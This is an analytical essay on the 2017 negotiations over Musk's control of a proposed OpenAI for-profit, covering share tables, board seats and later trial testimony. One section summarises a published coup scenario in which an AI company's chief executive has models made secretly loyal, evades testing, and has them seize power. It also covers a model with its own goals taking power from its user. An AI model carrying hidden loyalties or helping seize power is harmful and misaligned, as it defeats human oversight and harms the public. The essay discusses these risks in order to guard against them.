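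By September, when exact shareholdings were written down, the others were now offering Musk a majority. That month Birchall emailed Musk a tidier version of a table that, in Birchall's words, "Ilya and Greg are proposing". It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, leaving just under 16 percent for employees and anyone else. Brockman and Sutskever may have offered a majority only because they knew Musk would refuse anything less. Still, each of them would have held a stake more than a fifth the size of Musk's, about double what Zilis had suggested in August.

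In another exchange that month, they sent Musk a table for his approval, and Brockman explained how much each founder could afford to invest. Sutskever could put in more than $2.5 million if he borrowed from Brockman or Altman against stock he owned. Musk replied that they were "pushing too hard here" and that he was not OK with it.

A stake of 51.20 percent is a thin majority. If the company had sold new shares equal to just over 2.4 percent of the existing ones, and Musk had bought none of them, his stake would have fallen below half. The founders meant to raise far more than that sale would have brought in, so Musk's later claim that he expected to lose his majority of the shares is quite credible. His board seats, however, did not depend on his percentage.

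### Musk's plan for the board

Sutskever proposed a board on which Musk would have three seats and the other three founders one each. Each side would have had three votes, so either could have blocked the other.

Musk replied at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September. He began "Sounds good", then asked for four seats, one more than Sutskever had offered. Sutskever's offer would have given him a veto, but with a fourth seat he would have won every ordinary vote four to three, including the vote on who should be chief executive. Musk acknowledged this, writing that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

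Under Musk's plan, holders of common stock, mainly the founders and staff, would elect three directors, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. The first round of investors, among whom he expected to hold a "supermajority", would appoint four. The board would then grow to twelve, or to sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", by adding independents and people linked to later investors. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove any of these new directors.

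Musk worked out the votes only for a board of sixteen. He wrote that "we would have 7/16 votes", counting the four founders' seats together, and that he alone would have 25 percent, his "min comfort level". Any vote shares for smaller boards are inferred from the terms in his email, and a lawyer might have changed those terms before anyone signed them.

| Directors | Musk's four seats | All seven founders' seats | Votes needed to add a director |
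|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 88% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 78% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 44% | 15 |

At first sight the numbers support Musk. He would have lost his majority when an eighth director joined, and the others could have outvoted him once a ninth did. On a board of sixteen, he would have needed five directors besides his own four to win a vote. He accepted that if everyone else they had invited was truly against the founders, "we should probably lose".

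Musk could have blocked the board's expansion from seven directors to eight, which would have diluted his control. Adding an eighth director would have required six of the seven existing votes. The three co-founders had three votes, so they would have had to win over three of Musk's four appointees. Any two of those appointees could have kept the board at seven indefinitely, and Musk had a majority on a board of that size.

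He couldn't have packed the board, however. His four appointees were two votes short of the six needed to add one of his friends or remove a co-founder, so two of the other three directors would have had to agree. Accounts that describe his demand simply as total control can obscure this protection. But it protected the co-founders' seats and not their influence, because his appointees could still outvote the other directors four to three on ordinary decisions.

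Musk wrote that he did not expect to fill his four seats immediately. If he had filled only one, the board would have had four members, and the three co-founders could have added a director against his wishes, because a new director needed the approval of all but one member. He could have prevented this at any time by filling one more seat.

Musk could have argued that the need for money would force the board to grow regardless of his rule, because the company needed billions and a large investor could refuse to invest without a seat. This is probably the strongest reason to believe that his control would have shrunk. But he was going to provide most of the first money himself, and under his rule two of his appointees could reject any candidate an investor proposed. He could have chosen the investors he found easiest to work with, or gone without them for a while. He also didn't explain how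 anyone could change the rules themselves. With four of the seven directors and more than half of the shares, he might have been able to rewrite them unless the law or the charter prevented it.

The plan set targets for the board's size but no date for reaching them. Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that a guaranteed end to one-person control was non-negotiable, but Musk's terms sixteen days later didn't include one. In the meantime, the two had secured favorable share terms, and on 20 September they admitted that thinking about financial returns had kept them from pressing the issue of control.

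Musk didn't expect these terms to matter. He wrote that, in his experience, boards of good, smart people were reasonable, and there was "basically never a real hardcore battle" in which one vote decided the outcome. This was a poor prediction about OpenAI, whose directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned five days later, after employees protested, so a board can also win a vote and still fail to get its way. Musk's expectation was also a strange reason to insist on a fourth seat, since an extra vote would rarely matter if he was right.

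### The company registered on 15 September

Musk began the paperwork for a public benefit corporation while the founders were still discussing the board. In a September text to Zilis and others, he wrote that they should get going on the B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya", and that there was still no word from Altman. On 15 September, Birchall registered the company in Delaware as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The name followed the pattern of SpaceX's official name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation.

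In its 2025 countersuit, OpenAI unfairly presents the registration as the moment when Musk "began implementing his plan" for sole control. In notes of a September call that OpenAI itself later published, Sutskever asks for a new entity bound to the mission, and Musk offers to work out "the whole B-corp thing" the next day. Musk's text about his promise fits those notes. The registration created a legal shell but did not by itself settle who would own the shares or sit on the board. It is strong evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit in 2017, but it shows almost nothing about how he meant to control it.

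Five days later Sutskever and Brockman objected to the whole arrangement, and Musk ended the talks.

### What the founders said about the terms in court

According to CTV News, Altman testified to the jury in May 2026 that Musk had suggested early on taking 90 percent of the shares for himself, much more than anything in the emails. He said the figure later came down but "always was a majority".

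Altman was remembering a conversation from almost nine years earlier, but Zilis's August notes make a very high opening figure believable. She thought Brockman and Sutskever would each settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake, so they were presumably resisting an offer of a tenth or less. If the other three co-founders had each held exactly a tenth of his stake, and employees had held nothing, Musk would have owned 77 percent. By 4 September he wanted 50 to 60 percent, and the later table gave him 51.20 percent, which fits Altman's account that Musk started high and steadily came down.

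Altman said he objected partly on his colleagues' behalf. He testified that Musk was putting in a lot of money and a famous name, but that the proposed split ignored the work the others had done. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya". Sutskever, who had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

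Musk defended the majority in court by saying that he was providing the vast majority of the capital and needed to make sure the company "would go in the right direction", according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. This is a good argument for shares, which investors normally get for their money, but a weaker one for the board, because an investor who fears that a company will go wrong can ask for a veto over the decisions that worry him. Sutskever's three seats would have given Musk a veto over everything.

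The witnesses disagreed most directly over whether Musk's control would have ended. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports that Musk repeatedly said growth and new shareholders would dilute both his majority stake and his four of the seven seats. He compared the plan with Tesla, where he said he had started with a majority and now held about 15 percent. Altman replied that Musk had promised to give up control but wouldn't sign a contract requiring it. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman believed Musk "wanted to have long-term control" and would have had it under the structure he proposed.

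The email of 13 September is consistent with both men's testimony. Musk wrote that his control would change quickly, and he described a large board on which he would be a minority. But he gave no date for the change and kept the power to prevent it. Altman slightly overstated the terms when he said Musk would have had long-term control, since they only allowed Musk to keep it if he wanted to.

Musk's comparison with Tesla doesn't help him much. His stake there had fallen to 15 percent, but he was still chief executive when he gave that testimony, so he could stay in charge with a stake that small. SpaceX was a closer model, because OpenAI's new company would also have been private. When Musk offered SpaceX stock to OpenAI's first recruits in 2015, he told Altman that he could "pretty much do what I want" there because the company was private.

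The founders could have tested Musk's intentions with a clause reducing the number of directors he could appoint from four to two after three years, or one opening new seats on fixed dates without his appointees' consent. If he really expected to lose control quickly, he would have given up little by agreeing, so his refusal, if Altman remembers it correctly, counts against him. It isn't conclusive, because Musk had told Altman before OpenAI began that he didn't want to fund something that went the wrong way, and someone with that worry might refuse to hand over power on a fixed date to directors nobody had yet chosen.

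The founders also disagreed about who would be chief executive. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk at first seemed open to Altman taking the job, but later "said people needed to know he was in charge". Musk remembered talk of himself and Altman as co-chairs, but when asked who would have been chief executive, he said "I don't recall." Brockman's version is better supported, because he and Sutskever put nearly the same reason to Musk in writing on 20 September 2017, when nobody was preparing for a trial. The title would have added little to Musk's formal power, since a majority of the board could have given him the job or taken it from anyone else, but it would have shown everyone that he was in charge, which is the reason Brockman remembered him giving.

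Musk's complaint that the others went back on agreed terms has some merit against Brockman and Sutskever. They had offered him 51.20 percent, and on 19 September, the day before they objected, they were considering a "final commitment". OpenAI concedes that they "came close to accepting". The complaint is much weaker against Altman. Musk testified that Altman was supportive at first and then turned the others against the proposal, but Musk wrote in a September text that he was still waiting to hear from Altman.

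Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that Zilis, who had passed messages between the founders, told the jury that the discussions went on for weeks and covered many ideas, some of them crazy, and that the four founders never all agreed on any of them. According to JBizNews' *How a Mother of Elon Musk’s Children Became a Key Witness* (2026), she acknowledged that giving Musk a majority stake was among the options and said the group never discussed replacing the nonprofit outright. Her testimony supports Musk's claim that he was not trying to abolish the charity, but not his claim that a deal existed and was broken.

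### Mars and Musk's children

According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. OpenAI also says he wanted full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". Its account includes no recording or transcript of the Mars remark. Brockman's journal gives the remark some indirect support. In November 2017 he noted Zilis's view that Musk wouldn't put his own money at risk because he was "not going to give up on mars".

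If Musk did give Mars as his reason for wanting a majority, it was a bad one. A 51.20 percent stake would have been worth $80 billion once the company was worth about $156 billion. At the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay gave for OpenAI during the trial, a stake of less than 10 percent would have been enough. He would not have needed four of the seven seats to pay for a city on Mars. The plan would also have given the person in charge of AGI a very expensive private project that depended on the company's profits, which fits poorly with a charter meant to put a public purpose alongside profit.

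Altman testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen if he died, and that Musk answered with something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Bloomberg reports that Altman called this "a particularly hair-raising moment". OpenAI had told the same story in January 2026 in its commentary on the September call notes, but the story isn't in the notes themselves. The evidence is therefore one side's recollection, and even in Altman's version Musk said that he hadn't thought about it much.

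Musk's heirs would probably have received much of his power even if he had never thought about it. He wanted the right to appoint four directors to belong to the first round of preferred shares, which can be inherited. The job of chief executive would not have passed to his heirs. But if he had died while the board still had seven members, whoever inherited his shares could have appointed a majority of it, unless the lawyers had added a rule against that.

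## The "AGI dictatorship" argument

Sutskever and Brockman didn't tell Musk what worried them most about his control until the negotiation was almost over. On 20 September 2017, a day after they had been considering a final commitment, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had both signed, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world". Planning for success had seemed hubristic, so they had argued about shares and board seats without asking what the winner would control if OpenAI succeeded.

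The email also contains hard questions for Altman and some criticism of its authors. The case against Musk's control takes up only a few paragraphs, and it goes like this:

1. OpenAI exists to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship.
2. The proposed company gives Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".
3. Musk says he doesn't want that control, but his conduct in the negotiation makes it doubtful that he would give it up.
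4. The other founders couldn't restrain him by threatening to quit, because a company on track to AGI will matter more than any individual.
5. The founders can create some other structure that offers nobody such a path.
6. Therefore they should refuse the proposed one.

Sutskever and Brockman accepted that Musk didn't currently intend to keep control. They objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", and that objection holds even if he would never have chosen to. Musk could not easily dismiss the danger as imaginary, since he had been warning the others about Hassabis for years.

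The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from an email by Sutskever and Brockman. Readers can easily mistake it for Musk's, because the two men used it to describe his fear ("You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship") before adding that they shared it. Musk's own phrase, in February 2016, was "one mind to rule the world". Futurism credits the email to Sutskever alone, presumably because he sent it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* correctly names both men.

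### What counts as an AGI dictatorship

Sutskever and Brockman didn't define "AGI dictatorship", but they seem to have used it to mean one person holding unchecked power through control of AGI. People often discuss it together with three other dangers.

| Danger | Whom the AGI obeys | Who can still overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| AGI dictatorship | One person | Nobody |
| AI escaping human control | Nobody | Nobody |
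| Corporate monopoly | A company's managers | Directors, shareholders, courts, governments |
| Control by a state | A government | Courts and voters in a democracy; anywhere, soldiers and officials who refuse orders |

Learning how to make AI reliably obedient would deal with the danger of AI escaping control, but it would also make an AGI dictatorship easier to set up, because a dictator needs an AI that obeys him. Such safety research therefore could not have settled the founders' quarrel over who should be in charge.

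A monopoly or a state can also turn into a dictatorship. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats all three as versions of one danger, in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, company or person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains why most governments stop well short of that today. A government needs its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. If AI does their jobs, the government has much less reason to keep them, or the public they come from, on its side.

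### From a board majority to absolute power

Musk's terms would have given him a path to lasting control of the company, because he would have started with four of the seven board seats and could have stopped the board from growing. "Absolute" is too strong, since he couldn't have removed his co-founders from the board and would still have been subject to courts and regulators. The bigger gap in the argument is that Sutskever and Brockman didn't explain how control of the company would become control of the AGI, or how that would lead to dictatorship. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, is still subject to the law even though he holds a majority of the votes at Facebook's parent company.

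Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) supplies the missing steps. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to turn up, and any of them can refuse. AI that does these jobs better than people would remove the need to ask them. For the head of an AI company, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The company's AI becomes good enough to do AI research, and the chief executive replaces most of the researchers with it.
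2. He demands unrestricted access to the strongest model, perhaps on grounds of productivity, and the remaining employees find it hard to refuse.
3. He orders the model to make its successor secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next.
4. Armies and governments buy the resulting systems. They test them first but find nothing, because the company is far ahead of the testers.
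5. He orders the systems to seize power.

This hypothetical scenario requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published it in April 2025, and armies that hand over a good part of their fighting to machines. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so partial automation might be enough. That seems doubtful in an established democracy, where soldiers expect each other to stay loyal and the human part of the army might well fight back.

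Still, the scenario makes the 2017 argument much stronger, because it shows how AGI differs from oil or social media. People have always limited the power of owners and rulers by refusing to cooperate, but an owner of AGI could replace those people.

It also suggests that the founders spent most of August and September bargaining over the wrong things. Forethought wants strong, independent boards, but much of its advice concerns who can use the most capable model, whether anybody records what they do with it, and how many people have to approve. By that standard, a majority shareholder who never uses the model may be less dangerous than a chief executive with one vote and full access. Sutskever and Brockman came close to this point when they complained that Musk insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge. But they treated his insistence as evidence about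 his character and didn't discuss what a chief executive would be able to do.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong gave a reason to doubt that a benevolent dictator would be better than a reckless race. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to carry out the coup, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI turns out to have its own goals, it can then very easily take power from that person.

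### Whether Musk would have given it up

Musk's defence is that he never asked for permanent control. A week before the Honest Thoughts email, he had written that his control would "change quickly" as new directors joined. He had also written that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against the founders, which someone seeking a dictatorship would be unlikely to write.

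Musk's willingness to be outvoted on a board of sixteen offered little protection, because under his terms he could have decided whether the board ever reached that size. Sutskever and Brockman worried about the years before then, when the company might be making "genuine progress towards AGI" while Musk still had a majority.

But they had little evidence that Musk would cling to power. Their one example was that he insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the job. He may have craved control, but he may also have thought that a startup with four bosses would fail, or have asked for more than he needed, as negotiators commonly do. Altman later testified that Musk wouldn't sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. That is better evidence than anything in the email, though it comes from Musk's opponent in a lawsuit.

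Some of the reporting overstates the case against Musk. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman as saying that Musk wanted his control to pass to his children, but in his testimony Altman remembered only a "maybe", which doesn't show that Musk planned this.

Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary", so they allowed that he might be sincere and later change his mind. Their argument didn't require him to be unusually power-hungry. Forethought gives an example in which a leader might never consider a coup until he asks a superintelligent model with no safety restrictions how best to achieve his goals. The model recommends seizing power and drafts a plan that lets him deny serious wrongdoing. Nobody could sincerely promise in 2017 how he would respond to such advice years later. This is a much better reason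 for doubt than Musk's views on job titles, but it applies equally to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

### The power to quit

Musk had evidently told the others that their ability to leave was their greatest power. He was probably right in 2017. OpenAI had 55 employees that July and little of value besides their skills, so he would have controlled very little if Sutskever and a dozen researchers had left.

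He may have been asking them to give up some of that power, though. Sutskever and Brockman mention a "non-solicit agreement" they were about to accept. Such agreements usually forbid people who leave from recruiting former colleagues. The emails don't specify its terms or whom it would have bound. If it bound the founders, they could have quit but couldn't have recruited the team to join them.

Sutskever and Brockman answered that the company would become "much more important than any individual" once it was on track to AGI. This claim was tested six years later. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three days later, 745 of about 770 employees, Sutskever among them, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft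 had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

So the threat to quit still had enormous force at a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion. Sutskever and Brockman were writing about individuals, so this doesn't quite contradict them. OpenAI carried on when Musk left in 2018 and when Sutskever left in 2024. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board made interim chief executive, may be the closest to an exception. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in a deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

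The episode should worry anyone who counts on the staff to restrain a dictator. Musk's idea was that people could leave to stop a chief executive from abusing his power, but in 2023 they threatened to leave to bring Altman back, against the directors whose job was to oversee him. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion. They might not have defended Musk, and might have been more likely to walk out on him, since Altman testified that Musk's departure had cheered up employees who disliked his methods, as OPB reported. Whether the threat of quitting restrains a leader therefore depends on his popularity, which is a poor guide to who can be trusted with AGI.

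The 2023 letter also worked because OpenAI couldn't build anything without the people who had signed it. If AI learns to do AI research, a chief executive could let them go. Sutskever and Brockman would have had a stronger argument if they had said that the company would need its staff less, rather than that it would matter more than its staff. By that argument, the staff's success in 2023 shows only that OpenAI hadn't yet reached the stage that worried Sutskever and Brockman.

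### Some other structure

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that "we can create some other structure", but they didn't describe one. The closest they came was to say why they thought the existing nonprofit had succeeded: Musk and Altman were both in it, and Altman was "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They thought they were much worse at standing up to Musk themselves. That arrangement depended on both men staying. When Musk left the board five months later, only the other directors remained to counterbalance Altman.

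They also weakened their own case in the same email. They wanted to work with Musk so much that they were willing to give up their equity and personal control and to "make ourselves easily firable". If he had accepted, he could easily have removed two of the three people in a position to resist him.

The best available test of their claim is the structure that OpenAI adopted in 2019, in which a nonprofit board controlled a capped-profit company. The structure's own best test came in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the most powerful person in the company, by a simple majority. Legally, it worked as intended. The directors answered to no shareholders, so Microsoft could not vote them out despite having invested billions. Under Musk's terms, the other founders could not have dismissed him this way while the board had seven members.

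In practice the board lost in less than a week. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The nonprofit kept legal control throughout, but by then different people exercised it.

The board did limit Altman's power somewhat. He had to bargain for his return, and he and Brockman gave up their seats and accepted the investigation as part of the deal, which a dictator wouldn't have had to do. The directors may also have lost because they were poorly prepared, since they gave the staff almost no explanation. But a safeguard against dictatorship is weak if it depends on the directors being good at public relations.

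The board held an even stronger power that it didn't use. When Musk complained about OpenAI's valuation in October 2022, Altman wrote in a draft reply that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". It is hard to imagine this working. Most of the employees nearly left when the board dismissed Altman, and they would have had a much stronger motive to leave if it had cancelled their equity.

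Rulers have long divided their armies into rival forces to make coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of AI-dependent armed forces, argues that with AI this helps only if no single coalition can disable every route by which the others could recover control. The same rule is useful for judging structures like OpenAI's. In 2023, the staff, the investors and Microsoft could each have acted as a check on Altman, but they all wanted him back. Together they were able to overturn the board's decision to fire him, which was the only check that had been used.

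Sutskever and Brockman also left out the risk of refusing Musk. They wrote in the same email that joining forces with him gave OpenAI its greatest chance of success. They also said they feared a DeepMind dictatorship. If OpenAI failed, DeepMind would be more likely to win, so refusing Musk could have made an AGI dictatorship more likely overall.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that either OpenAI or DeepMind is certain to build AGI first, and that OpenAI's chance is 30 percent with Musk and 10 percent without him. Suppose also that if DeepMind wins, there is a 20 percent chance that Hassabis becomes a dictator, and that the equivalent risk at OpenAI would be 5 percent under a safer structure without Musk. Refusing Musk then leaves a total risk of 18.5 percent, of which 18 points come from DeepMind and half a point from OpenAI. Accepting his terms gives a lower total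 as long as his own chance of becoming a dictator, if OpenAI wins, is below 15 percent, which is three times the risk under the safer structure.

The argument therefore also has to assume that doing without Musk wouldn't greatly reduce OpenAI's chance of success. Relying on that assumption was a gamble in September 2017, when the founders had no other plan for raising billions. It turned out well, because OpenAI found the money elsewhere and caught up with Google.

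### Altman and other small groups

The argument can also be applied to Altman. Formally, he has held much less power as chief executive than Musk asked for. He told the court in 2026 that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, and in 2023 he had one vote on a board that could dismiss him. But since November 2023, nobody can be confident that a board could dismiss him and keep him out. According to Bloomberg, former directors testified that they had removed him partly for "resistance to board oversight". Sutskever and Brockman cited much weaker evidence when they doubted that Musk would give up control. Their argument is weaker against Altman's legal powers than against the terms Musk wanted, but about as strong against the power Altman has in practice.

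The argument also applies to small groups. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its next system, and some of them begin using it to consolidate power. Apart from the powerful AI, this group resembles the four founders in 2017. The scenario would also fit the board of five that Altman proposed in 2015, if its members had used the technology themselves.

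A group is safer than one person as long as its members need each other, because any of them can object, vote against the others or go to the press. Forethought worries that AI would end this dependence, since someone who took power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. One member of a five-person council could take sole control this way without anyone outside noticing.

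So the argument, if it is sound, applies more widely than intended: it counts against any arrangement in which a handful of people hold AGI and nobody outside can inspect what they do with it. Forethought recommends that companies record who uses models without safety restrictions, divide development among separate teams, and let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. It also wants employees and legislators from all the major parties to know what the systems can do. Forethought admits that a determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards, but thinks they would still help because many people who would never try to create an opportunity to seize power would take one if it arose.

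Forethought's report gives some support to the original case for OpenAI, because it finds the danger significantly higher when one project is far ahead, as Altman and Musk feared Google would be. But it considers the danger serious even among several companies of similar strength, since any of their chief executives might try to seize power. A rival laboratory may stop one company from getting too far ahead, but it doesn't limit the power of the people who run the rival. Stuart Russell went further at the 2026 trial, where, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he said that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity.

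The founders were better placed than most to agree on limits. Forethought argues that everyone, including powerful leaders, has a reason to want protection against a seizure of power before anybody knows who will be able to attempt one. In September 2017 Musk feared Hassabis, and Sutskever and Brockman feared both Hassabis and Musk. A rule that restrained whoever won would have suited all of them. But they could impose one only on OpenAI, and Musk might reasonably have asked why he should accept limits that didn't apply to Hassabis.

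### The replies of 20 and 21 September

Musk replied at 2:17 in the afternoon, nine minutes after the email arrived, and made no such argument. He wrote that he had had enough and that this was "the final straw". He told his cofounders they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. The jury saw his email in April 2026, according to the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen.

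Fifty-one minutes later he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". He had also said in August that he'd had enough and then carried on negotiating, but this time he stopped.

Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms, but said they hoped to resolve their concerns and asked all four founders to meet that day. It was Musk who withdrew the offer, so OpenAI's heading for these emails, "We rejected Elon's terms", isn't quite accurate. Altman appears only as a recipient until the following morning.

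Musk's reaction doesn't settle whether they were right about him. He might have ended the talks this way because he wanted control or nothing, or because he felt that his partners had changed their minds at the last minute. His suggestion of going back to the nonprofit, where he would not have had a majority, counts somewhat in his favour, but he was soon trying to move OpenAI into Tesla, where he was chief executive.

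Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He didn't comment on the argument about dictatorship or answer the questions Sutskever and Brockman had asked him. OpenAI's post gives 2:17 p.m. on 20 September as the time of all three replies, which makes Altman appear to answer in the same minute as Musk, but the copies filed in court show the later time.

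On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit. She wrote that they knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. Two days earlier, they had warned that their power to quit would fade.

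## Trust and motives among the founders

In the second half of the Honest Thoughts email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote about Altman and themselves. They began by praising Altman, telling him that when they were stuck he had "always had an answer that turned out to be deep and correct". But they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiation, "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the score that a system is trained to minimise, so they meant that they couldn't tell what Altman was trying to achieve.

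Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Sam Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and then asked how it connected to his political goals. They didn't name those goals, but in July 2017 Altman had launched a project to recruit candidates for office in California.

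Sutskever and Brockman were gentler with Altman than with Musk, although they struggled to understand why either man wanted to be chief executive. They concluded that Musk craved control, but only asked Altman to explain himself. They had some reason to treat the two differently, because by their account Altman had "stood his ground" on who would control AGI when they were ready to ignore the question. But Altman would also have resisted Musk if he wanted the top job for himself, so his resistance is weak evidence of his motives.

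Altman seems never to have answered the questions in writing. The closest he came was an August 2018 email to Musk, quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. He wrote that he would probably take no equity in the planned for-profit because "I'm not doing this for the money anyway", though he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. He was writing about money, but Sutskever and Brockman had asked about a title and about politics, and he could have wanted power without wanting equity. At the trial, Molo presented their questions to the jury and accused Altman of being fixated on being chief executive, according to The Mendocino Voice and California Insider.

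### What the authors admitted

Sutskever and Brockman then admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They also said they had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

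The confession fits what they did. In August they had called a guaranteed end to one-person control non-negotiable, but by 19 September they were close to committing without it.

The confession is also believable because they sent it to the two men they were bargaining with, who could have used it against them. It may have been partly tactical, since people accept an accusation more easily from someone who has just admitted a fault.

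### Altman's ten days

Zilis talked to Altman on 22 September and sent Musk a summary that afternoon. She wrote that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He had told them he needed to step away for ten days to think about how much he could trust them and wanted to work with them. He would then decide how much time to give OpenAI. He also disliked how much they told the staff about the negotiations, because he thought it distracted everyone.

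Altman was right that Brockman and Sutskever had been inconsistent, since they had offered Musk a majority of the shares and then objected to his control at the last moment. But his criticism can also look like a deflection, because they had questioned his own trustworthiness. Calling them "childish" is harder to defend if he meant their email of 20 September, which raised the most serious question of the negotiation. The word may not be his, though, because Zilis was paraphrasing him for Musk, who was himself angry with the two men.

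Altman told Zilis that he was happy to keep the nonprofit, which could also help OpenAI raise money. He said that "Holden" was annoyed by the move to a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though there was no firm commitment. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes this to be Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI board member, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

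### Brockman's billion

Brockman also kept a journal, which the judge quoted in her January 2026 order (reproduced by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In an entry she dates to September 2017, he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Then he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would wreck "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

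Musk's lawyers used the entry as proof of Brockman's greed. OpenAI responded at length to Musk's use of the journal in January 2026 but didn't address this passage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. The passage is hard to rebut, because Brockman plainly wanted to be very rich. By the time of the trial, he held about $30 billion worth of OpenAI shares, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

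Greed alone doesn't explain why Brockman turned Musk down. He thought the company had the best chance of success with Musk, and Brockman's proposed 11.01 percent stake would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9.1 billion, ignoring dilution. His complaint about "the economics" makes more sense if he wrote the entry before he and Sutskever proposed those shares. PC Gamer dates what seems to be the same document to August, when Musk was probably offering much less.

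### One sentence read two ways

By November the for-profit talks were over and Musk wanted a commitment. OpenAI says that in early October Zilis relayed his conditions: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a ban on recruiting colleagues if they left. The two men hadn't agreed. On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote in his notes that they had concluded "we truly want the b-corp". Later in the notes, he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

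Musk's lawyers quoted this as evidence that Brockman was worrying about how to hide a plan. They argued that the other founders were assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while privately intending to convert it, and that Brockman knew the assurance was false.

OpenAI reads the passage as Brockman deciding not to lie. In this reading, "committed" meant accepting Musk's conditions, and Brockman thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then start a for-profit without him. In the next line he drafted what they should say: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape".

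OpenAI's reading of this sentence is better. Brockman wrote it while preparing for a meeting with Musk, and his notes of what Musk said come further down the page. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) places the sentence after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it sound like an admission. According to his notes, Brockman told Musk something close to what he had drafted, that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit "and to fundraise there".

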